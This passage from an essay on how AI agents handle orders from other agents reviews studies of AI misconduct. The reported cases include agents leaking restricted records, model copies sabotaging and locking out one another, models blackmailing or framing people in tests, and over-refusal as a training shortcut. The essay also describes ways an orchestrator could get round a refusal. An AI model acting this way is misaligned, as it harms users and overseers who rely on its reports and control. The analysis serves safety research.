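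Deadlines reduced compliance with rules more than direct claims of authority did. In one version, the rule was worded as a statement of fact, the fine was small and inspections were unlikely. Under those conditions, an urgent deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9 per cent or less. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, complied 67 per cent of the time when told that the user was overriding the rule, compared with 9 per cent under the deadline. The pressure in this study came from people and organisations, but if agents react similarly to one another, an orchestrator could get other agents to break a rule more easily by citing an urgent deadline than by claiming authority.

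Sometimes an agent shares restricted information without asking whether the requester is allowed to see it. In another test, Ma and colleagues had an employee request information through an assistant, which passed the request to a specialist agent with access to confidential personnel, finance or security records. In 70 of 90 runs, the employee received restricted information they were not entitled to see. The specialists had a channel for asking about a requester's permissions but used it in only six runs. Each time, they had already read the records, and they never asked what the employee was allowed to see.

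This is the confused deputy problem, and the researchers made it likely. They told the specialist to trust its colleague, and the request arrived without a record of the employee's permissions. When they changed the software to send those permissions with the request, one model leaked no restricted information in 20 further runs. The original result therefore shows that agents seldom make up for a missing check, but it doesn't measure how often they would leak data in a well-built system.

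### Peers

Learning what a peer had done influenced Zhang's agents less than a claim of permission did. In 104 runs, the agents learned that another agent had changed the protected test and, in some runs, that it had been penalised for doing so. None of them changed the test themselves. Zhang told the agents that a peer's behaviour is not permission, but none changed the test in the 30 runs without that instruction either.

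Okamoto and colleagues found much stronger effects. When the purchasing assistant learned that another company had been fined, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8 to 92 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash's from 12 to 80 per cent. News that a peer had escaped an audit reduced compliance significantly in only two of the twelve models. The assistants had a reason to respond that Zhang's agents lacked, because the news was evidence about the risk of being fined. An agent can use a peer's experience as evidence without accepting the peer's authority.

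Agents may also defer to a majority. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent recommend whether a conference should accept a paper. Three of the four reviews were vague and argued against the conference's real decision, while the fourth was specific and supported it. A second agent then made the final decision. The agents sided with the vague majority on 20 to 71 per cent of papers, depending on which of eight models they used.

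Some of the models would have disagreed with the conference's decision anyway, and that decision may have been wrong, so Xie and colleagues also asked the models to decide from the paper alone. Across all eight models, they sided with the vague majority 17 percentage points more often than those decisions would predict. The excess was zero for Claude Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3. Removing the reviewers' numerical scores made almost no difference, so the models were responding to whether the reviewers argued for or against the paper rather than to the scores.

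The second agent rarely overruled the first, matching its recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. When the researchers told it to overrule recommendations that merely counted votes, it still agreed in 891 of 939. Much of this agreement could be independent, since both agents had the same material. But a company that adds a second agent to review the first shouldn't assume that the second will often disagree.

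The models did better when they could look up the answer, but having the evidence available is not always enough. In a simulated court, Xie and colleagues planted a false statement about a case's history in one lawyer's argument and gave the judge a correct record. The judge repeated the error in only 2.9 per cent of rulings. Ma and colleagues' reviewers could also have looked up the answer, but they were less likely to try when the reporter was powerful.

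In these experiments, the researchers wrote the peer messages themselves. Zhang also observed 42 teams of three agents that shared a message board. When one agent posted a diagnosis, the others usually inspected the code before accepting it. Zhang did not add an agent that urged the rest to break the rules, so the result is only weak evidence of whether agents would resist a persuasive one. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents in a real attack used exploits that other agents had shared, and there is so far no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the attack.

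Peers can also come into conflict when none of them has been put in charge. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Copies of every model it tested began sabotaging the others' work, and some locked the others out of their accounts. Copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs, while in most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 the conflict ended by force or was never settled.

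Some of the peaceful endings were questionable too. In several Mythos 5 runs, agents that lost a winner-take-all contest abandoned the language their users had asked for. No user had agreed to the contest, so on the delegation view the losers had no authority to give up their assignments.

### Other reasons an agent might comply

An agent may follow an instruction because of where the instruction appears. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions, such as two different formats for the same output. They kept the wording fixed and varied its position, the type of message that carried it and the label that named its source. The models followed the first of two conflicting instructions 72 to 95 per cent of the time when both were in the same message, but only 23 to 63 per cent of the time when they were in separate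 messages.

Instructions from the operator, the business that deploys a model, are supposed to outrank a user's. But when an operator's instruction at the start conflicted with a later one, every Qwen model tested usually followed the later one. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models usually followed the operator when they acted at all. So if an experimenter puts a manager's order last and a model obeys it, the model may be responding to the order's position rather than the manager's authority.

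An instruction's position may explain some of the effect of pressure in Okamoto and colleagues' study, where an employee's request came after the regulation. It is less likely to explain why deadlines worked better than direct overrides, since the employee delivered both. Laddha and colleagues used simple conflicts with little at stake and did not test the leading commercial models, so position may have less effect on an agent deciding whether to delete a database.

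The models also seldom mentioned the conflict. By the researchers' keyword count, at most 2.92 per cent of replies to two conflicting instructions flagged the conflict or hedged. If the testing agent in the migration behaved like this, it would follow either its developers or the orchestrator, and the manager would not learn that the two had disagreed.

To find out whether an agent can recognise legitimate authority, researchers would need to send it the same order with and without a valid approval it could check. Zhang's study contains no valid permission to change the test, so an agent that refused every request for an exception would get a perfect score. Okamoto and colleagues likewise count every uncertified purchase as a failure and never give the assistant a genuine legal exemption.

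Researchers would also have to decide which orders were legitimate before they could score the responses. Zhang counts any change to the protected test as a failure because a higher-priority instruction forbids it, which is roughly how a delegation theorist would judge it. A service theorist would also ask whether keeping the faulty test helped the agent do what it already had reason to do. Counting how many agents changed the test cannot settle that disagreement.

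## What agents should be trained to do when another agent gives orders

A developer who trains a sub-agent has to take a side in that disagreement, because training rewards some responses to an orchestrator's orders and penalises others. Each of the four accounts of authority supports a different rule for what to reward.

### Four rules for a sub-agent

A delegation theorist would train a sub-agent to check the source and scope of an order, and to comply if both are clear, even when it would have done the work differently. If either is unclear, the sub-agent should ask the principal instead of relying on the orchestrator's assurances.

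Under the consent view, both the developer and the model have obligations. The sub-agent, or the firm that runs it, needs a real option to decline, such as a chance to answer before work begins. The developer should not penalise the sub-agent in training for declining, or count a "yes" it was trained to give as agreement. If sub-agents are only tools, the consent rule protects the people and firms behind them, so the vendor's agent should decline whatever the vendor has not agreed to.

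On the service view, a sub-agent should defer to an orchestrator on the kinds of decision where deferring has improved its work, and use its own judgement elsewhere. Somebody has to track those results, so a new orchestrator would begin with authority over little more than coordination, such as the choice of a common date format, and gain more as the results showed that deferring to it helped.

A procedural theorist would train the sub-agent to ask for reasons when an order has serious consequences, to log the order and its own reply, and to send objections to someone other than the orchestrator. The sub-agent should then carry out a decision it argued against if the people affected had a fair hearing.

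| Rule | "Skip the backup" | "Approve without the last tests" | "Grant administrator access" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check source and scope | Ask the manager, who never mentioned backups | Stop testing if the developers left that to the manager, but don't certify missing tests | Confirm that the company asked and that the vendor allows it |
| Keep a real option to decline | Treat the earlier "Understood" as covering the job, not this risk | Decline the false approval | Decline anything the vendor has not agreed to |
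| Defer where it helps | Follow the orchestrator on speed, but not on risks to customers | Follow it on which tests to run first, but report accurately | Grant what the vendor already had reason to grant |
| Keep reasons, records and appeals open | Wait for someone else to review the order | List the missing tests in the approval | Log the request and let the vendor review it |

The four rules agree more than the theories behind them do. Under all four rules, the testing agent withholds the false approval, and the coding agent raises the matter with someone before it copies records without a backup. A developer could train for both behaviors without deciding which theory is right.

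The rules no longer agree if the manager replies that she understands the risk and wants the backup skipped. Under the delegation rule, the coding agent should now go ahead, within the law and the company's contracts, while under the service rule it should still hold back for the customers' sake. Under the procedural rule, it should wait until the customers have been heard, and under the consent rule it might decline, leaving the manager to find another way.

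The delegation and consent rules also conflict over harmless work. Suppose a sub-agent declines an authorised request to rename some files and gives no reason. If its developer rewards compliance, the sub-agent loses the option to decline, but rewarding the refusal would make it an unreliable tool. The conflict is serious only if the sub-agent has moral status, because a mere tool has no choice of its own for training to undermine.

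### Training models to rank instructions

Developers have made the most progress with a version of the delegation rule. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues began this work at OpenAI (*The Instruction Hierarchy*, 2024) because models often gave text from strangers the same priority as instructions from an application's developer. In one of their examples, an email assistant opens a message from Bob telling it to forward him the whole inbox, and the assistant forwards it.

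"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes how OpenAI researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow lower-level instructions that fit with higher-level ones and to disregard those that don't. To teach it to follow compatible instructions, they split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts placed at different levels, and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level one, or to refuse if it couldn't otherwise proceed. The model's resistance to attempts to extract its developer's instructions improved by 63 per cent. Its resistance to jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety training, improved by over 30 per cent, although the training data contained none. But it sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests.

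Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, developed OpenAI's more recent method. They state the ranking precisely. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that the i-th role allows, starting with the role of highest priority. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

Suppose the testing agent's developers require every approval to be accurate, and the orchestrator tells the agent to stop testing at 11 p.m. Some responses satisfy both, so the agent should give one of those. If the orchestrator tells it to certify tests it never ran, no response satisfies both, and the agent should ignore the order. The orchestrator in the migration put both instructions in one message. An agent that took the formula literally would ignore the whole message, including the reasonable instruction to stop testing, so a model needs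 to apply the formula to each instruction separately.

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes three problems with rewarding a model for obeying the right instruction. The model may fail because the task is too hard rather than because it ranked the instructions badly. A second model acting as judge may score the answer wrongly. And the model being trained can earn high rewards by refusing nearly everything. Guo and colleagues therefore used simple tasks, such as answering only "yes" or "no", and had a short program check each answer. Another model wrote messages meant to make the first one break the rule, testing drafts against it and revising them. In some tasks, a request only looked forbidden, such as one for a password that the instructions described as not confidential, and refusing it counted as failure.

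The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 robustness tests from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. When Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack the models and let them refine their attempts, the success rate per task fell from 36.2 to 11.7 per cent, and to 7.1 per cent when the trained model also checked its own answers for violations. The model also got better at resisting attacks that used a fake system message to hand authority to the attacker, much as an orchestrator might falsely claim to speak for a developer. However, when the researchers trained an attacker model against the finished version, the attacker gradually succeeded more often, so results on a fixed set of attacks are weak evidence of how well a model would resist an opponent that keeps learning.

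Another technique marks every piece of text with the role it came from. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that this mostly changed how readily a model refused and did less to improve how accurately it resolved conflicts. The paper's own method trains models on a five-level ranking of instructions and treats a violation at the top as worse than one at the bottom. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) proposes adjusting the ranking while a model runs, because rankings learned in training have proved brittle in several tests.

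A sub-agent may need more than five levels, because it could receive instructions from company policy, its developers, the manager, two orchestrators, several project files and other agents. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) labelled each instruction with a number and told models to follow the lower number when instructions conflicted. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7 per cent of 853 tasks, which had up to 12 levels. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4 per cent, although OpenAI had reported over 99 per cent for GPT-5 on tests with two levels.

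The scoring was strict, since one missed instruction failed the whole task, and newer models may well do better. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 improved from 15.5 to 60.9 per cent when it reasoned for longer. A more troubling result came from a version where the higher number wins. Zhang and colleagues changed the numbers slightly without changing their order, and for five of the six models they tested, at least 8 per cent of the coding tasks switched between pass and fail. A company should not get different behaviour because it gives its orchestrator priority 57 instead of 55 when the order of priorities is unchanged.

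Zhang and colleagues assigned the priorities at random, so their test measures whether a model can follow a ranking, not who deserves which rank. Researchers also know less about agents carrying out tasks than about models answering prompts. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that an earlier test that included tools gave models ready-made tool calls instead of letting them choose what to do in a changing environment.

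Even a perfect ranking of instructions would not stop the coding agent from obeying the order to skip the backup. The manager never mentioned backups, so the order doesn't conflict with any higher-ranked instruction. Under Guo and colleagues' formula, the two sets of acceptable responses overlap, and the coding agent should comply. A ranking only settles conflicts between instructions, so the coding agent also has to notice when an order goes beyond what its principal wanted, even if no instruction forbids it.

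### Learning whom to trust

The service rule requires a sub-agent to recognise when another agent's judgement is better than its own. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, trained agents to judge this from their peers' track records.

They first showed that ordinary training doesn't achieve it. They trained small models to answer questions after seeing five earlier rounds in which one peer was always right and another always wrong. They then swapped the two, so that the reliable peer gave the wrong answer. Accuracy usually changed little, which means the models had mostly ignored the record. But when both peers were wrong, one model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 73.0 to 5.4 per cent, because it had learned to copy its peers but not which of them to copy.

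Zhou and colleagues separate the two judgements. The agent first sees only the past rounds and must name the most reliable peer, earning a reward if it is right. It then sees the new question, the peers' answers and its own notes on their reliability. With this training, the same model's accuracy rose from 73.0 to 81.1 per cent when it saw only the peers' answers, and from 86.5 to 100 per cent when it also saw their reasoning. Adding the reward without separating the steps reduced accuracy with answers alone to 62.2 per cent, because the model could guess the reliable peer from the current answers without studying the record.

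Larger models benefited from the two steps without further training. When three of four peers gave deliberately flawed answers, Gemini 3 Pro answered all 40 science questions correctly, compared with 36 on its own.

If an agent trusts orchestrators according to their records, a dishonest one could exploit this by giving good orders for a month and then one very bad one. When a peer with a good record started giving wrong answers, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40 per cent, which Zhou and colleagues rightly took as proof that the model was using the record. A developer can limit the damage by keeping separate records for different kinds of decision, so that a thousand good orders to copy files don't lead the agent to trust an order to delete them.

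These peers offered answers rather than orders, so the training teaches agents to recognise expertise. Expertise is still a better basis for trust than a brand label, which Mao and colleagues found could mislead orchestrators about their sub-agents. But it doesn't show whom a peer acts for, so an agent that learned only to trust reliable peers might obey one that has no authority over it.

### The zone of indifference

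The coding agent could rank every instruction correctly, know the orchestrator's record and still carry out the order to skip the backup without questioning it. The order would then fall within what Tomašev and colleagues call the agent's "zone of indifference", which they argue is dangerously wide in current models.

Tomašev and colleagues' argument concerns chains of agents. Suppose a manager asks for the old database to be "ready to retire" by Friday, meaning that someone should archive it. The orchestrator tells a coding agent to "clear out the old database", and the coding agent tells a helper to "delete the old tables". No message triggers a safety filter, because deleting tables is ordinary work. Each agent changes the instruction only slightly, but the company loses the data it meant to archive. In their words, each agent has acted as "an unthinking router". In a longer chain, the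 instruction has more chances to change meaning, and the last agent has the least information about what the manager wanted.

They also borrow the idea of an *authority gradient* from aviation, where large differences in rank and experience can stop crew members from speaking up. Senior people may also assume that juniors know more than they do and give them incomplete instructions. Similarly, a capable orchestrator may overestimate a smaller model and leave out details it needs, and the smaller model may be so inclined to follow instructions that it doesn't say anything is missing.

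Tomašev and colleagues propose "dynamic cognitive friction". When an order passes every filter but is still too ambiguous in context to follow without checking, an agent should challenge the sender or ask a person to confirm. In the database example, the helper could ask whether anyone had archived the tables. The friction has to be dynamic because a fixed list of forbidden words would either miss "clear out" or stop every routine clean-up.

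They also recommend steeper authority gradients for irreversible tasks, which seems to conflict with their view that steep gradients silence objections. The two are compatible if "steeper" means that fewer agents can approve a deletion, but any agent can question it.

### What a check costs

Suppose agents in a large company relay 10,000 orders, of which 1 per cent are unauthorised. A check catches 90 per cent of the unauthorised orders and wrongly halts 2 per cent of the authorised ones.

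| | Halted | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised orders | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good orders | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All orders | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The check stops 90 of the 100 unauthorised orders, all of which would otherwise have gone ahead, but it also stops 198 authorised ones. More than two-thirds of its halts are mistakes, even though it correctly allows about 98 per cent of authorised orders, because those orders are so much more common than unauthorised ones.

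Leaving aside the resources it uses, the check is worthwhile if 90 unauthorised orders would do more harm than 198 needless delays, that is, if an unauthorised order does on average more than 2.2 times as much harm as a delay. An order that could destroy customers' records easily meets that condition, but an order to rename a folder probably doesn't.

The people who review the halted orders also get tired. Reviewing all 288 at ten minutes each would take 48 hours. Anthropic reports that when a task needs dozens of approvals, users sometimes stop paying attention to the requests. If a reviewer approved half of the halted orders without reading them, 45 of the 90 unauthorised orders would go through.

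Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, shows the user a whole plan at the start, which the user can edit and approve, and can still interrupt later. In the migration, if the manager had approved a plan to "back up, copy, test, switch over", the order to skip the backup would have contradicted it, and any sub-agent with a copy of the plan could have seen that.

A company can also check only the orders that matter most. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 orders are irreversible, and 20 of those are unauthorised. Checking just these 500 would catch 18 of the 20 and wrongly halt about 10 authorised orders. The other 80 unauthorised orders would go through, but the company could still undo them.

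Adding more checks along the chain gives less protection than one might expect. If three agents each check every order and their mistakes are independent, almost no unauthorised order gets past all three, but they halt about 582 authorised ones. If the agents run on the same model, they may all miss the same ten unauthorised orders. One good check by an agent that can see the manager's original request is probably better than three by agents that see only the last message.

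When Guo and colleagues left tasks that penalise needless refusals out of training, their model became slightly more robust, at 95.7 instead of 94.1 per cent, but its helpfulness score on safety-sensitive conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613. A developer who measures only how many bad orders an agent refuses will tend to produce an agent that also refuses too many good ones.

An agent can often question an order without stopping work. The coding agent could ask the manager about the backup, prepare the new database while it waited, and make a backup anyway if no reply came, since that would take only twenty minutes.

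### Training the agent that gives the orders

Sub-agents would need fewer checks if orchestrators gave better orders. An orchestrator's first duty is to stay within its own scope and give each sub-agent no more than the job needs. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes an orchestrator that sets four things for each new sub-agent: its goal, the background information it sees, its tools and its budget. The orchestrator is then trained on the sub-agents' feedback. But according to *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), most work on training orchestrators covers when to delegate and to whom, but not which resources each sub-agent may use. An orchestrator that learns only from finished tasks has reason to grant too many permissions, because a sub-agent with too few fails visibly, while extra permissions do no harm until someone misuses them.

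An agent that gives orders should also give reasons that the recipient can check. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* explains that each step in a chain may compress or lose the context of an order, until a tool receives a request that identifies the software but not the user. "The manager approved this at 9:40; here is her message" is therefore more useful than "this is urgent". A developer who rewards orchestrators when other agents comply could teach them to write persuasive reasons instead of true ones. The reward should depend on whether the stated approval exists and covers the act.

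*Accepting a refusal* is harder to teach, because a sub-agent's refusal can keep the orchestrator from earning its reward. The orchestrator could start new copies until one agreed, rephrase the order to hide the problem, or split it into harmless-looking parts. It should be free to reassign work that a sub-agent couldn't do, for instance for lack of a tool. But if the sub-agent refused because the act seemed wrong or unauthorised, the orchestrator should pass the objection to the principal, or at least show it to the next agent. Developers could test this by building a justified refusal into a training task and penalising the orchestrator if any agent performs the forbidden act.

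An orchestrator should immediately pass on an order to stop, even if it thinks its principal is mistaken, because if it held the order back, it would be deciding whether its principal could control it. It may object afterwards. It also needs to keep track of which agents it has started, and which agents those have started, so that it knows which ones to tell.

Subordinate agents can reasonably demand less proof for an order to stop than for an order to act. A coding agent that obeys a false order to stop usually loses only a few minutes, so it should pause first and check afterwards, unless pausing would itself do harm. An agent that passes on alarms from hospital monitors, for example, should keep working while it checks, or hand over to a nurse.

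### Obedience and moral judgement

Developers still have to decide what a sub-agent should do when an order is properly authorised but seems wrong. They could train it to obey the chain of command strictly, or to act on its own moral judgement.

OpenAI gives the fuller case for relying on the chain of command. Greater intelligence doesn't by itself settle how to weigh one value against another. If the only rule were to be "helpful and safe", each model would decide what that meant, and the public would have nothing definite to criticise or change. Written rules also make behaviour easier to predict. OpenAI adds that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or what safeguards exist elsewhere. A sub-agent that has seen one message from an orchestrator usually knows even less. It might refuse to delete medical records without knowing that the patients had asked for this. Tomašev and colleagues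 likewise think current agents severely lack the ability to make moral decisions.

No major developer asks for obedience without exceptions. OpenAI (2025) tells models to follow users and developers unless an instruction falls into specific categories that require a refusal or a safer answer, but such rules cover only the harms that somebody foresaw.

The main risk of strict obedience is that it leaves no check on whoever is at the top. A company director who wants to falsify safety records today needs help from engineers, clerks and managers, any of whom might refuse or tell a regulator. If obedient agents did all that work, the director, or someone who stole the director's password, would only need to give one instruction.

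Independent moral judgement would restore some of that resistance and cover cases that no rule mentions. Some evidence suggests that developers can teach it, or at least teach moral reasoning that carries over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes fictional tests in which Claude could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations reduced this only to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

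In another set of examples, the user rather than the assistant faced a dilemma, and the assistant gave careful advice. Training on this set reduced the rate to about 1 per cent, as did training on the largest set of near-copies of the test, which was about 28 times the size. The resulting model also behaved better on a broader assessment.

But Kutasov and colleagues tested whether a model would do wrong to achieve a goal, not whether it could tell a bad order from a good one. A supporter of strict obedience can use the same finding to argue that, if explanations carry over better than examples, developers should explain to sub-agents why a manager's approval matters instead of only showing them agents that wait for it.

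The tests also illustrate the main risk of independent judgement, that an agent may act drastically on a mistaken view of what matters. Copies of a model are likely to share the mistake, so a thousand of them might all refuse a lawful order that only one human employee in a thousand would wrongly consider immoral. An attacker could also persuade an agent to abandon its duties by inventing a moral emergency, and the principal might not learn why the agent's behaviour had changed.

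A developer can reduce both risks by letting an agent refuse an order and report its reasons, but not lock the manager out or secretly undo the work. An agent limited to refusal needs much less trust. If the testing agent wrongly refuses to approve a sound database, the work is delayed by a night, but if it wrongly deletes the database to protect the customers, the company may lose their records. Under this limit, agents would still resist a director's order to falsify safety records, and their moral mistakes would usually cause no more than delay.

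The limit works less well when delay itself causes harm. If the vendor's system were leaking medical records and its agent refused to halt the transfers because it distrusted the orchestrator's motives, more patients would lose their privacy every minute. Developers would have to train that agent to check for the leak independently before refusing.
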